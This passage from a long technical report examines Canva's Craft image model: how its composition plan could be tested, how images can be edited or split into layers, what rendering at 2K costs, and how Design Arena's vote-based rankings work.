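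*PlanViz* (2026) found a similar gap on tasks such as drawing routes and workflow diagrams. Three of the four models whose written plans it examined could produce a sensible plan, but none could turn its plan into a useful picture. Infographics have similar requirements, so a good planner alone would not make Craft good at them.

### What a test of Craft would need

GoT-R1's error rates are a poor guide to Craft's. GoT-R1-1B is a small autoregressive model that makes 384-pixel images, and Gonuguntla's position prompts involved two objects and no lettering. Craft makes whole designs at a much higher resolution, with a renderer of unknown type. The same test could work on Craft, but Canva would have to provide the plan behind each image, accept edited plans, and let testers keep the random noise fixed. A tester could then swap two boxes in the plan and check whether the image changed to match.

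The scoring would have to check which object is in which region. When Han and Zhang swapped the regions for two objects, the average overlap with the original layout fell from 0.87 to 0.02 if each object had to match its own region. If either object could match either region, the overlap was 0.88, so the score did not detect the swap. Testers would also need to compare a poster's planned and rendered wording, and ask people which element they noticed first. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* measured the overlap of planned and rendered text boxes, but a correctly placed headline can still be too prominent or not prominent enough.

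If Craft met 97% of simple position requests, as leading models do, 300 prompts would produce only about nine failures, too few to show reliably how often the planner or the renderer was at fault. Getting enough failures would take several thousand simple prompts or a smaller set of harder ones asking for crowded menus and infographics.

Testers without access to the plans could still send Craft pairs of prompts such as "a cup to the left of a jug" and "a jug to the right of a cup". A large difference in accuracy would reveal a bias toward placing objects in the order they are mentioned. It would not show that the planner caused the bias, since models with no known planning stage have it too.

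## Whether a plan makes images easier to edit

Canva claims that Craft can change one element and keep the rest of the composition intact. This could mean that the other elements keep their positions, sizes and wording, or that the rest of the picture stays identical, pixel for pixel, as it does when a designer moves one object in an editable file. A composition plan makes it easy to preserve the layout and wording but does not ensure that the pixels stay the same.

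Suppose the café from the earlier example raises the price of a flat white from $4 to $5. Only one character of the plan changes, so the renderer receives the same instructions as before for the cup, the headline and the logo. But the plan leaves details such as the cup's rim and handle to the renderer, so they may change when it draws the poster again.

### Keeping the other pixels the same

A diffusion model starts from random noise, which is one cause of unwanted changes. A program can remove this cause by reusing the same seed, the number from which it generates the noise. With the same seed, plan and settings, the model makes practically the same picture every time.

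The edit can still affect the whole picture. Every patch can draw on the entire plan through attention, so a new price slightly alters the network's estimates everywhere. The next step starts from the altered image, and the differences can grow over a few dozen steps. The new poster may look much like the old one, but the cup could change. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* reports an experiment that moved the planned boxes and kept the starting noise. It measured where the text appeared, but not how much of the background stayed the same.

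*SAEdit* (2025) describes an editing method with a similar limit. It changes only the encoded text, so how cleanly it can alter one attribute depends on the image model's biases.

Masked regeneration gives a firmer guarantee. The program marks the area that may change with a mask, which is 1 inside the area and 0 outside. After each step, it overwrites everything outside with a copy of the original that has the matching amount of noise:

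next input = mask × new image + (1 − mask) × noisy original

By the last step the copy has no noise left, so the area outside the mask matches the original. Many models work on a compressed version of the image, and decompressing it can shift colors slightly. Software can fix this by pasting the original pixels back at the end.

A plan with coordinates can help here by supplying the mask. The box around the price covers 2.9% of the café poster, so changing the price could leave the other 97% unchanged. Larger edits are harder. To make the cup 10% wider and taller, the mask has to cover about 30% of the canvas, plus the cup's shadow, which has no entry in the plan. If the mask leaves out the shadow, the bigger cup will still have its old shadow.

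The renderer can also receive the original image as a reference. Training on before-and-after pairs teaches the network to copy whatever the user didn't ask to change. It can then adjust the shadow without a mask, but the program doesn't enforce the copying, so small changes can appear anywhere.

*Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing* (2025) describes a compromise for models that build an image from coarse token maps to fine ones. The program encodes the original image, keeps the coarser maps and regenerates the finer ones from a new prompt. The later it starts regenerating, the more of the original it keeps. The coarse maps hold the broad layout, so this method would work better for changing the cup's glaze than for moving the logo.

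All of these methods can work without a composition plan, and a system that plans still needs a similar method to keep pixels outside the edit the same. In its reported claim, Canva does not specify which of these methods, if any, Craft uses.

### Editing by instruction

Many current models edit images by instruction. The user supplies a finished picture and a request such as "change the price to $5", and the model returns a new picture.

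In *Beyond Plausibility*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of these editors on the kind of material that Canva's customers make. They started from the source code of 153 slides, charts, web pages and vector graphics. For each of 1,740 edits, they made a controlled change to the code, such as a new color or a larger font, and rendered the result. This gave them the exact image that a correct edit should produce and showed which pixels should have changed. The editors received only the original image and the instruction.

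The preservation score covers the pixels that should have stayed the same:

preservation = average share of those pixels whose color changed by no more than 2, 5, 10 and 20 units

On this scale, a difference of 2 is barely visible. If the four shares were 90%, 92%, 95% and 99%, the score would be their average, 94. The fidelity score measures how much closer the edited area came to the correct result, from 0 for no progress to 100 for a match. A composite score combines these two scores with scores for the location and strength of the change.

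| Editor | Preservation | Fidelity | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 84.5 | 37.1 | 47.1 |
| FireRed-Edit | 85.1 | 13.4 | 21.9 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 87.2 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| BAGEL | 68.8 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 91.6 | 3.8 | 8.8 |

A high preservation score alone doesn't show that a model edits well, because a model can keep the rest of a poster intact by barely editing it. FLUX.1 Kontext had the highest preservation score of the eleven editors but made very little progress on the requested changes. An untouched copy of the original would score 100 for preservation and 0 for fidelity. Testing Canva's claim therefore requires both measurements.

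The scoring is strict about position because Wang and colleagues compared pixels without first aligning the content. An editor that shifted a whole slide slightly would lose points for something a viewer might not notice. But the scoring is lenient about small details, because plain background probably makes up much of a typical slide and is easy to preserve. An editor can therefore score 85 even if it damages labels and icons.

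The instructions contained exact values, such as color codes and "1.5×" for font size, so vague requests don't explain the low fidelity. A plan could state the same numbers, but it would help only if the renderer followed them better than these editors did. The study did not compare editors that plan first with single-pass editors.

### reComposer's editable plan

*RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by researchers at Apple and Tufts University, that lets users edit the plan directly. Its planner, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, first asks about details missing from the request and lists its own assumptions, such as a character's age. It then divides the job into up to ten types of plan element: subject, composition, background, lighting, palette, style, typography, reference images, reference text and charts. It should leave out any that don't apply, such as lighting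 for a flat icon.

Each element has an editor suited to it, so users can drag and resize regions of the composition, choose colors from swatches and pick fonts. They can also make broader requests in words. If someone asks for a "softer" character, the planner might propose changes to the palette, lighting and style, which the user can review before applying.

Users also choose how strongly each element should influence the image:

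- "None" leaves the element out of the image but keeps it in the plan.
- "Guide" makes it a loose suggestion.
- "Strong" asks for close adherence, with some room to adapt.
- "Locked" asks the model to preserve it as faithfully as possible.

The café's designer could lock the composition and set the palette to "guide", for example.

When the user clicks "Generate", the software combines the elements into one long prompt of text and pictures. The prompt contains an overall description, the aspect ratio, and each element's details and level of influence. Some elements also have a preview image, and the composition can include box coordinates. An image model, either Gemini 3 Pro Image or Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, then makes the whole picture from this prompt.

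"Locked" is therefore a strongly worded instruction, not a mask. The previews give the image model something to copy, so a subject can stay recognizable from one version to the next, but the complete prompt that Li and colleagues print doesn't include the previous finished image as a reference. In one of their examples, a designer changed an infographic's font with the composition set to "strong", and the layout also changed slightly. Someone exploring ideas may welcome that variation, but a café that only wants to change a price would not.

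#### Comparison with ordinary prompting

Eight professionals tried reComposer and a chat interface in sessions of about an hour. They included designers, an art director, a marketing manager and an engineer, and each brought a task from their own work. The researchers varied which interface they tried first.

Participants made an average of 11.4 edits with reComposer and 4.8 with chat, a statistically significant difference. Seven of the eight adjusted the influence settings, and six wanted to use the system at work. One participant complained that asking the chat model to "zoom in" could "completely change the layout". Some had to restart their chats because the model had stopped making the changes they asked for.

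The higher number of edits suggests that people found the plan easy to work with, though they might also have made more edits because each one achieved less. All the participants worked at one technology company and were using reComposer for the first time. The study also did not measure how much of the picture stayed the same after each edit, which is the most important limitation for Canva's claim.

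Li and colleagues use a Gemini chat about an infographic for a museum to illustrate the problem with re-prompting. The first image showed a corridor lined with exhibits. When the user asked for a circular layout, the model kept the corridor and added circular decorations. When the user asked for a grid, the layout changed, but so did the labels, colors and panel contents. The researchers chose this single conversation to make their point, but it shows that an edit can fail by changing either too little or too much.

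The researchers also ran reComposer without a user, to check that its extra processing did not make images worse. On GenAI-Bench, which scores how well images match 1,600 prompts, the results were nearly the same with the plan (0.884) and without it (0.883). On Qwen-Image-Bench, whose 1,000 prompts are more complex, the score fell from 60.2 out of 100 without the plan to 56.9 with it.

Lettering was one of the main reasons for the drop. For text accuracy, the AI judge failed 81 of 355 images made without the plan and 138 of 297 made with it. The totals differ because the judge chose which qualities to score in each image. The preview images help keep a design consistent, but their placeholder words often ended up in the final picture. This may happen less in normal use, since users typically set the important wording themselves, but a system that plans posters with preview images would have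 to guard against it.

### Turning a finished image into layers

Magic Layers, which Canva launched in March 2026, seven months before Craft, makes edits after the image is finished. According to destinationCRM's *Canva Introduces Magic Layers*, it analyzes a picture's structure, identifies how the elements relate, separates them and turns the lettering back into editable text boxes. Digital Camera World's *It’s a kind of magic* reports that it uses the Canva Design Model to recognize what the shapes represent, whereas a traditional vector tool only traces their outlines.

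Cameron Adams, Canva's chief product officer, told Fast Company Middle East that users can correct the spelling in a converted picture, change the font or translate the words. They can also move, resize or recolor an object, or delete it without leaving a hole. The café could convert its poster once and type a new price whenever it liked, without another prompt.

To do this, the software has to solve two problems, which *PixelART* (2026) sets out in describing its own system for splitting images. It must assign each visible pixel to a layer, and it must fill in whatever the front layers hide. A layer usually stores red, green and blue values for each pixel, plus an opacity called alpha, which runs from 0 (transparent) to 1 (solid). Stacking one layer on a solid background gives:

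visible color = alpha × front color + (1 − alpha) × background color

Working backward from the finished picture is hard, as the steam in front of the café's wall shows. A spot with a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be white steam at 50% opacity over a wall with a brightness of 0.6, or the same steam at 20% opacity over a wall of 0.75. Each pixel has three color values, and from these the software has to estimate seven: three for the steam, three for the wall and one for the opacity. Many combinations reproduce the picture perfectly, so the software has to pick a likely one based on its training.

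*Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) describes a diffusion model that splits a picture into layers, and points out that users can then change one layer and leave all other content exactly unchanged. This guarantee doesn't cover the split itself, which can replace hand-painted lettering with an ordinary font, or put the cup on one layer and its shadow on another. Layers also limit what users can change. Moving the cup is easy, but showing it from above or lighting it from the left requires a new drawing.

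One report on Craft says that its bounding boxes make the conversion to layers faster and more accurate. EconoTimes mentions the conversion but not this advantage. It is plausible if Canva keeps the plan and passes it to Magic Layers. The plan would give Magic Layers the price's approximate position and intended text, "Flat white $4", leaving less to detect. Magic Layers could even correct the text if the renderer had misspelled it.

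Boxes would not help much with the rest of the work, because they do not trace the outline of a cup, separate steam from a wall or show what is behind an object. They also record where the plan placed an element, which may not be where the renderer put it. If a user downloads a Craft image as an ordinary picture and uploads it later, the boxes no longer help unless Canva can match the file to its plan. A fair test would convert the same Craft images with and without their boxes and compare the time taken and the errors in the layers.

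### Generating the layers directly

A model can avoid this guesswork by generating the layers from the start. *LaDe* (2026) describes a diffusion model that expands a short prompt, then generates a complete design together with its separate, transparent layers. For the café poster, it could draw the wall behind the cup as part of the background layer, so no later step would have to invent it. The same model makes an ordinary flat image when the number of layers is set to zero. It can also split an existing image into layers, after describing the image in words and dividing the description among them.

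A model must generate more data for a layered image than for a flat one. Ten full-size layers of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, each with an opacity channel, have about 168 million values, or 13 times as many as one flat image of that size. Compression reduces the amount of data, but standard image compressors handle only three color channels. *LaDe* builds on a model with such a compressor, so it adapts the compressor to handle opacity too.

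In Craft, the elements are reportedly separate in the plan, merge when the renderer draws the picture, and become separate again in Magic Layers. This is an indirect way to make objects movable, but a renderer that draws everything together can make the light, shadows and overlaps agree, and it doesn't need layered training data. Rendering also doesn't discard the hidden parts of objects, because the plan contains only descriptions and boxes.

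The two approaches can be combined. *Editing Images into Reusable Layers via Compositional Edit-Prior Distillation* (2026) notes that developers usually train systems for splitting images separately from systems for editing them. Its system, LayerEditor, takes a flat picture and an instruction and produces the edited picture and its layers together. A user could ask for a larger cup with a matching shadow and still move the price by hand afterward.

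### What Craft users can edit now

Canva's announcements cover three different kinds of editing, and only layer editing is clearly available for Craft images:

| What the user edits | What happens to everything else | Status in Craft |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Positions and sizes can stay fixed, but the renderer may redraw the details | No confirmed way to edit it directly |
| The image | Depends on a mask, or on how well the model copies the original | Canva claims targeted changes and has announced more advanced features |
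| The layers | The other layers stay exactly the same | Available through Magic Layers |

CMOtech reported that Magic Layers launched as a beta for single-page PNG and JPG files in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. According to PetaPixel's *Canva’s New AI Tool Turns Flat Images Into Editable Layers* (2026), it is a premium feature, and each use counts toward a monthly allowance shared with Canva's other premium AI tools.

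Someone who mainly needs a poster with editable text could skip Craft and use Canva AI 2.0, whose designs already have separate elements. The Letter Two's *Canva Was a Design Platform With AI Tools* reports that Canva AI 2.0 launched as a research preview for the first million people to find it, and that Adobe had offered layered image editing since 2025.

The evidence on Craft's own edits is Canva's statement about its architecture, as reported by EconoTimes, and no published measurement supports it. Canva is unusually well placed to provide one. It could change one element in a template file, export the old and new versions, and ask Craft to make the same change to the old one. Wang and colleagues' scores would then measure how much of the requested change Craft made and how much of the rest it kept.

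Outside testers could run a rougher check through the API. They would generate several images from the same prompt to see how much the cup varies by chance, then change only the price in the prompt and generate more. If the cup varied just as much as before, rewording the prompt does not preserve the cup, whatever Craft's plan contains.

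## Rendering at 2K in many shapes, and what it costs

The boxes in the café plan sit on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units, so the same plan could work for a thumbnail or a billboard. But the renderer has to produce a specific number of pixels, which limits how small the lettering can be and largely determines how much computing an image takes.

### What "up to 2K" can mean

The term "2K" has no single definition. In cinema it means a frame 2,048 pixels wide and 1,080 high, while shops often use it for monitors of 2,560 × 1,440. For image generators it usually means about 2,048 pixels on a side, which fixes the size of a square but not of any other shape:

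| Reading of "2K" | Size of a 16:9 image | Total pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The longest side is 2,048 | 2,048 × 1,152 | 2.4 million |
| Same total as a 2,048-pixel square | about 2,731 × 1,536 | 4.2 million |
| The shortest side is 2,048 | about 3,641 × 2,048 | 7.5 million |

The last reading is unlikely, since it would make a wide image almost as large as what most people call 4K. The launch coverage doesn't specify which of the others applies to Craft. The Japanese report by 久遠 (2026), *Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力*, gives the resolution only as 2K. Other services use the term just as loosely. In the developer documentation of Magnific, which also sells image generation, "2k" is a tier, and the exact pixel size also depends on the aspect ratio.

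Canva's developer page *Create design resize job* lists the size limits for custom editable designs: each side can be 40 to 8,000 pixels long, and the total area can be up to 25 million pixels. Those limits apply to the document, which may contain a much smaller picture. A 2,048-pixel-wide Craft image would have to be enlarged to 2.4 times its width to fill the largest square design.

Print shops commonly ask for 300 pixels per inch. If Craft's longest side is 2,048 pixels, an A4 flyer would have about 175 pixels per inch, which is fine for a picture of a cup but makes small text look soft. Converting the lettering to live text with Magic Layers would avoid this, because software can draw a font sharply at any size.

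Resolution also affects whether the renderer can form the letters. The café's price, "Flat white $4", has 13 characters in a box 360 units wide, so each character is about 57 pixels wide on a 2,048-pixel canvas and 28 on a 1,024-pixel one. On a crowded menu with lines 15 units high, a line is about 31 pixels tall at the larger size and 15 at the smaller. Many image transformers process images in patches 16 pixels square, so at the smaller size a line would be less than one patch high.

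This benefit depends on the renderer drawing all those pixels itself. Some systems make a smaller image, then enlarge it with a second network. The enlarger can sharpen the edge of a cup, but it can't reliably recover a letter that was illegible in the small image. Canva's reported description doesn't rule out an enlarger.

### Training one model on many shapes

Early diffusion models mostly learned from square crops. Cropping a poster 1,000 pixels wide and 1,400 high to a square removes 29% of it, quite possibly including the headline or the price. A model trained on such crops learns to produce designs whose text is often cut off mid-word.

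Developers can avoid most of this by grouping the training images by aspect ratio, a technique known as bucketing:

1. They choose a list of sizes with different shapes but nearly the same number of pixels, such as 1,024 × 1,024, 832 × 1,216 and 1,344 × 768.
2. A program assigns each image to the closest shape, shrinks or enlarges it to cover that size, and trims the excess. The poster above would go to 832 × 1,216 and lose only about 4% of its width.
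3. Each training step uses images from a single group, because the hardware processes a batch as one block of numbers and every image in the block must have the same dimensions.

Stability AI trained SDXL this way and also conditioned the network on the target size. Transformers can instead pack patches from images of different shapes into one long sequence and block attention between images.

A fixed list of more than 30 ratios would fit training on images grouped by shape, but Canva may have chosen the shapes its customers use most. The list also doesn't show that Craft handles every shape equally well. If Canva's library has far more square posts than long banners, the renderer has had much less training on banners.

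#### Positions the model has not seen

A transformer needs information about each patch's position, because attention by itself ignores order. Some older models learned a vector for every position. Such a model, trained on a grid of 64 × 64 patches, has no vector for column 65, so a developer has to interpolate the learned vectors to cover a larger grid.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding. Before two patches are compared, the network rotates their vectors by angles proportional to their positions. For positions m and n and a rotation speed θ, the comparison depends on the difference between the angles:

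mθ − nθ = (m − n)θ

The network can therefore learn what "three columns to the right" means anywhere in the image. It rotates some values by row and others by column, at many different speeds.

The formula works for any grid size, but a larger grid contains distances that were absent from training. A model trained on 64 columns and asked for 128 may repeat objects or produce an incoherent overall arrangement. One remedy is to divide every position by two, so that column 100 gets the angles of column 50. This keeps the angles within the range used in training but puts neighboring patches only half a step apart, which can blur fine detail. Developers therefore often stretch only the slow rotations, which encode broad position, and leave the fast ones unchanged. They usually also train the model for a while at the new size.

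A larger image also needs more noise. When an image doubles in width and height, one old pixel becomes a block of four. Averaging four independent noise values halves the noise, so the cup remains visible through noise that would have hidden it at the smaller size. In the formula for noisy images given earlier, *a* = 0.5 at 1,024 pixels hides broad shapes about as well as *a* = 0.2 at 2,048. A model that kept the old schedule would spend too few steps at the noise levels where the layout forms. A composition plan would reduce the harm by supplying positions, but the renderer would still have to arrange whatever the plan left out.

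### A new plan for each shape

A renderer that can draw any shape still needs a plan that suits the shape. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units,

width in pixels = width in units × canvas width / 1,000

and the height works the same way with the canvas height. A logo box of 200 × 200 units covers about 410 × 410 pixels on a 2,048 × 2,048 canvas, but only 230 × 410 on a canvas of 1,152 × 2,048, the shape of a phone screen. A round logo would have to become an oval or leave almost half of its box empty.

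The whole café plan has this problem. The table shows its boxes in pixels if nobody changes the coordinates:

| Element | Square, 2,048 × 2,048 | Phone screen, 1,152 × 2,048 | Web banner, 2,048 × 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1,720 × 410 | 968 × 410 | 1,720 × 102 |
| Cup | 1,024 × 1,024 | 576 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 256 |
| Price | 737 × 164 | 415 × 164 | 737 × 41 |
| Logo | 205 × 205 | 115 × 205 | 205 × 51 |

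A program could correct the proportions without a planner. On the phone screen, it would keep the logo's box the same width and reduce its height from 100 units to 56. But the cup would be 576 pixels across, with large gaps above and below. A better layout would enlarge the cup to 800 units wide and 450 high, about 922 pixels each way, and move the other elements to make room. It would also break the headline into two lines, so that each letter of "mornings" gets 121 pixels of width instead of the 74 that each of the headline's 13 characters gets on one line.

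The banner needs a different composition. Stacking a headline, a cup and a price in 512 pixels makes all of them small, so a designer would probably put the cup at one end and the words beside it. Rescaling the square plan's boxes can't produce that arrangement.

The planner should therefore have the shape before it places any boxes, which is why Chen and colleagues' plans begin with the aspect ratio. If the user picks a shape from a menu, the software can pass it to the planner with the prompt. If the planner doesn't have the shape, the renderer must either follow badly proportioned boxes or depart from the plan. Canva has not described how Craft handles this, but its templates would be good training material, since they include tall stories, wide slides and many other formats. Designs adapted from one format to another would be even better, because they show the same content arranged for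 two different shapes.

Anyone with API access could request the same poster in several shapes. If the cup and the words stayed in the same relative places on a long banner, Craft would probably be stretching one layout. A sensible rearrangement would help users, but it would be weak evidence of a planner, because a single-pass model trained on many banners could also produce one.

The editing problem also returns with new shapes, because a café that generates a square post, a phone story and a banner may get three different cups. To get a matching set, the café could generate one image, convert it to layers and rearrange them for each shape, although someone would have to extend the background.

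### The cost of more pixels

Craft's renderer is undisclosed, so the following figures are for a typical latent diffusion transformer and may not match it. Such a model works on a compressed image, commonly an eighth of the original width and height, and groups it into 2 × 2 blocks, so each token represents a 16 × 16 pixel patch.

| Canvas | Tokens | Attention pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
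| 1,152 × 2,048 | 9,216 | 84.9 million |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 16,384 | 268.4 million |

Doubling both sides of the square quadruples the tokens. Every token can draw on every other, so the number of pairs rises sixteenfold.

The total cost rises by less than that, because much of a transformer's work treats each token separately. For a standard layer with n tokens and vectors of length d, the number of calculations is roughly proportional to

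n × (6d + n)

where the 6d covers the work on individual tokens and the second n covers attention. With d = 3,072, going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens multiplies the total by about 6.2. Attention's share of the work grows from 18% to 47%.

The price therefore depends on what "2K" means. If it refers to the longest side, an image for a phone screen costs about 45% as much as a square one by this formula. If it means a fixed number of pixels, every shape costs about the same.

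The formula also shows how much computation a plan adds when it is included in the renderer's input as text. A 1,000-token plan adds about 30% at 1,024 × 1,024 but only 9% at 2,048 × 2,048, where the image tokens greatly outnumber it. At high resolution, a detailed plan therefore adds fairly little to the renderer's work, though the planner takes much longer to write it than the renderer takes to read it.

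### The wait for the plan

A renderer can work on all 16,384 image tokens at once, but a planner that writes token by token can't give the coordinates of the price before it has settled the cup. The total wait is roughly

time = plan tokens / tokens per second + network runs × time per run

Chen and colleagues' plans averaged 542 tokens with basic fields and boxes, and 1,374 with every field. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, generating them would take about 5 and 14 seconds. Any written reasoning before the plan would add to that time.

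The planner's size limits its speed because the hardware must read the network's weights from memory for every token. A model with 2 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second could produce at most 500 tokens per second for one user. With 20 billion parameters, the limit would be 50 tokens per second, and a 500-token plan would take at least 10 seconds instead of one. Larger planners did better in the ByteDance experiments, so a company that chooses a smaller planner for speed gives up some quality.

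Software can recover part of the lost time. A server can write plans for many users at once, so each reading of the weights produces a token for every plan. This lowers the cost per plan but doesn't shorten the wait for any one user. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This suits plans well because much of a JSON file is predictable. Software could also insert the brackets and field names, leaving the model to write only the values. A user who wants several versions of one layout needs only one plan.

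### Fewer steps and the faster versions of Craft

The usual way to speed up a diffusion renderer is distillation, which here means training a model to reach in a few steps the result the original reaches in many. In one form, a copy of the model learns to match two of the original's steps with one. The copy then becomes the teacher for another round, so four rounds reduce 64 steps to four. The copy can also learn to produce the exaggerated prompt effect with one run of the network per step instead of two.

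Another form replaces the step-by-step matching with a second network, which learns to distinguish the fast model's images from real ones or from the original model's. The fast model learns to produce images that are harder to distinguish. This can keep images sharp at very low step counts, but may make them less varied.

Small lettering is likely to be one of the first things to degrade, since a diffusion model normally forms it in the last steps. A distilled renderer could also follow its plans less closely, so a developer would need to measure plan fidelity again after distillation.

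Distillation alone can leave a planned system surprisingly slow. Suppose a plan takes 5 seconds and the renderer needs 50 steps with two runs each, at 0.1 seconds per run:

| System | Plan | Rendering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s |
| Renderer distilled to 4 runs | 5 s | 0.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Distilled renderer and a planner five times as fast | 1 s | 0.4 s | 1.4 s |

The renderer in the second row is 25 times as fast, but the user gets the image less than three times as fast because planning takes up almost all of the remaining wait.

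Canva appears to be working on both stages. EconoTimes reports that model distillation and a custom inference engine (the software that runs a trained model) support two faster versions meant to reduce the cost of generating images. The engine is reportedly for planning, which makes sense given this arithmetic. Canva also claims a tenfold speed-up over its first internal version of Craft, but early prototypes are often slow, so the claim is hard to interpret without knowing that version's speed.

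久遠 reported on 28 October that the faster versions, Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast, were still in development. Canva had announced no release dates. Craft-ultrafast might use a smaller planner, a shorter plan or no plan at all, in which case results from Craft would not apply to it.

### Prices and the reason for an in-house model

The launch coverage doesn't give an API price or a measured rendering time per image. Prices elsewhere are a poor guide to how much computation an image needs. Magnific charges twice as much for its 2k tier as for its 1k tier, but the illustrative transformer needs about six times the computation when both sides of the image double. Presumably the price also covers other expenses, or Magnific accepts a lower margin on large images.

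Canva's reasons for wanting a cheaper model are better documented. In August 2026 it cut its revenue growth forecast from 30% to 20%. According to 송, chief executive Melanie Perkins said the average AI task had cost too much and Canva had relied too heavily on frontier models. *Canva was the rare startup that grew fast and made money* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Perkins told Fortune demand for the new AI features had far exceeded expectations, and that Canva had slowed their release while it reduced costs.

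Free accounts make the problem worse. 董's *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检* reports that Cliff Obrecht, the chief operating officer, told colleagues that free users had cost very little to serve before AI and much more afterward. Canva said its own image and video models were faster and cheaper than those of the top AI laboratories, but they were not ready in time for the release, so it had to use more expensive outside models.

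The size of the saving from Craft is unknown. Mediaweek's *Canva's AI 2.0 push turns design tool into workplace rival* reports Canva's claim that its in-house models were up to seven times faster and 30 times cheaper than comparable frontier models. Canva made that claim at the launch of Canva AI 2.0 in April, six months before Craft, and "up to" describes the best case. The claim may also compare Canva's running costs with other companies' prices, which include profit. Osmonbekov reports Perkins as saying that the cost per task fell by nearly 90% between April and August. Craft was not yet publicly available then, so most of that saving probably came from other changes.

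Saving money explains why Canva built its own image model, but not why it added a planner, because a single-pass model would also have reduced its dependence on outside companies without having to write a plan. A planner can still recover its cost if it reduces the number of wasted images. If a single-pass image costs 1 cent and 60% of images are usable, for example, each usable image costs 1.67 cents. If planning adds 0.2 cents per image, the planned system is cheaper once more than 72% of its images are usable. Canva could check this from how often Dream Lab users discard an image and try again, but it has not published those figures.

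## What people prefer when they compare Craft with other models

Canva has not published how many Craft images users keep, so the best public evidence of how much people like them comes from votes. The rankings Canva announced are from the voting site Design Arena. The start-up investor Y Combinator's profile of the site, *Design Arena*, lists a team of three and a founding date of 2025. The founders had noticed that language models could pass bar exams but still designed interfaces with white text on a white background, and they wanted a standard way to measure taste and usability.

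### From votes to ratings

Design Arena's *Methodology* describes how the site collects pairwise votes, or choices between two images, in a small tournament:

1. A visitor enters a prompt, and the site sends it to four models chosen at random.
2. The visitor sees the results two at a time, without the models' names, and picks a winner from each pair.
3. The two winners meet, and so do the two losers.
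4. A fifth vote breaks the remaining tie, presumably the one between second and third place.

The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, to give each competitor a strength:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A program finds the strengths by adjusting them repeatedly. In the standard version of the calculation, each round gives every model

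new strength = wins / Σ over opponents [votes against that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

Suppose Craft has won 57 of 100 votes against one rival, and both start with a strength of 1. Craft's new strength is 57 / (100 / 2) = 1.14, and the rival's is 43 / (100 / 2) = 0.86. Another iteration gives the same values, so the program stops. With dozens of models it takes longer, and Design Arena stops once the estimates change by less than 0.0001 or after 200 iterations. The calculation accounts for each opponent's strength, which matters because first-round winners go on to face each other.

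The last step turns strengths into ratings:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

Craft's rating would be 23 and the rival's −26, a lead of 49 points. Only the difference matters, so a leaderboard can add the same constant to every rating. Differences work as they do in Elo, the rating system for chess players:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 50-point lead, which can put one model well above another on a leaderboard, therefore means winning only about 57% of comparisons. A 200-point lead means winning about 76%.

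Chance has a large effect when a model has few votes. The margins below are for a model that wins about half its comparisons, and they treat every vote as independent:

| Votes | 95% margin on the win rate | 95% margin on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 percentage points | ±96 |
| 200 | ±7 percentage points | ±48 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 percentage points | ±10 |

Design Arena excludes models with fewer than 50 votes from its main charts and typically treats results as preliminary until a model has 200 votes. The last row agrees well with Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a separate ranking that gives a margin of ±9 for many models with about 5,500 votes.

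The votes are not fully independent, because each image appears in two or three of the five votes in a session. On average, 200 votes come from only about 80 images, so an image that happens to turn out well or badly affects more than one vote, and the true margins of error are wider.

### Craft's debut

According to the figures that 송 relays from Canva, Craft entered Design Arena as the fourth-ranked image model overall. Its places in four categories were:

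| Category | Craft's place | Models ranked |
|---|---|---|
| People and portraits | 1 | 87 |
| Landscapes and nature | 1 | 85 |
| Abstract images and patterns | 2 | – |
| Products | 4 | – |

송 also repeats Open Magazine's warning that these are a company's claims and not a universal measure of ability. The launch coverage gives no ratings or vote counts, so the size of Craft's lead in portraits is unknown. Craft could be winning anywhere from 50.5% to 60% of comparisons with the second-placed model, for example.

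Small leads are common at the top of these rankings. On 21 November, the top six models on Arena (2026), a different voting site with a similar name, were within 50 points of one another. If Craft had only 200 votes in the portrait category, its margin of ±48 points could span a similar number of places.

A new model can take a while to collect votes on Design Arena. If the site drew evenly from 87 models, Craft would appear in about one session in 22 and receive an average of 2.5 votes each time, so it would need about 1,740 portrait sessions to reach 200 votes. The site may draw from a smaller pool, in which case Craft would need fewer sessions.

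Ranks also go out of date quickly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* reported second place in August 2026, but by 21 November the model had dropped to seventh. Craft's fourth place in October is therefore weak evidence of where it stands in December.

Even so, Craft's fourth-place debut on Design Arena suggests a large improvement on earlier models from Canva's subsidiary Leonardo. Lucid Origin ranked 80th of 87 on Arena in November. On Artificial Analysis's late-September list, the fourth-placed model led Lucid Origin Ultra by 240 points, enough to win about 80% of comparisons. Craft is far ahead of its predecessors if fourth place on Design Arena represents a similar standard.

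### How fourth place becomes second laboratory

TechRadar's *Canva Craft vs ChatGPT* quotes Canva calling its research group "the world's second most advanced lab for image generation", behind OpenAI. Fourth place would make Canva the second-ranked lab if OpenAI holds the first three places and each lab counts only once.

The claim depends on which list is used:

| Ranking | Places held by OpenAI | Next laboratory |
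|---|---|---|
| Design Arena, October (Canva's account) | 1 to 3 | Canva |
| Artificial Analysis, late September | 1 to 3 | SpaceXAI |
| Arena, 21 November | 1 to 4 | Microsoft |
| Arena's art category, 29 November | 1 to 3 | Microsoft |

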